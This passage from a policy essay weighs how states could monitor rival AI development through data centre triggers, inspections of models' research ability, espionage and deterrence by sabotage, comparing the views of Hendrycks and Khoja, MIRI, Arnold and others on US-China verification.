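Data centres are easy to see, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that their size and heat make them hard to hide underground. Wildeford and Delaney expect this to change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or build concealed ones. They add that even if AI development happened in the open, a rival might be unable to judge how dangerous a system was. A foreign intelligence service could photograph every data centre in the United States and still not know which of them were running automated AI research.

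Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs a line it can monitor before it can make the threat, and needs inspections to monitor the line. MIRI sees only one way out, which is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, and it calls this unprecedented and likely to be resisted as blackmail.

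A trigger on data centres could make the problem less circular, because a state can see them without anybody's permission. The state could treat a new data centre above an agreed size as grounds for an inspection, in which inspectors would test the model's research ability before internal use begins. The trigger would come early and often be a false alarm, and the tests would show which alarms mattered. This combination borrows from MIRI's essay and Hendrycks and Khoja's, but neither proposes it. It depends on the rival agreeing to inspections before a crisis, and on what would happen if it refused, since an honest government might also refuse in order to protect its companies' secrets.

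Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage, which needs no agreement, and move towards verification as states come to see its value. Arnold thinks espionage is part of the problem, because spies who watch a rival's progress are also well placed to steal its methods, and the rival can't tell which they are doing. Governments might also release false information to look less advanced than they are, which would encourage rivals to discount reassuring evidence. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

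Arnold thinks China can probably monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because security at American AI companies has been lax, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. Chinese firms publish many of their models' weights, but this gives Americans a good view only of finished products, not of private research. A trigger on research ability or internal use would therefore give Beijing earlier warning than Washington.

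*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep advanced models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor and interfere with each other's progress. American companies now have good reasons to improve their security, since a thief could copy a model's weights long before its release. If they succeed without offering China some other form of access, China would lose much of its view of what the models can do and would have to rely more on what it can see from outside, where false alarms are most common.
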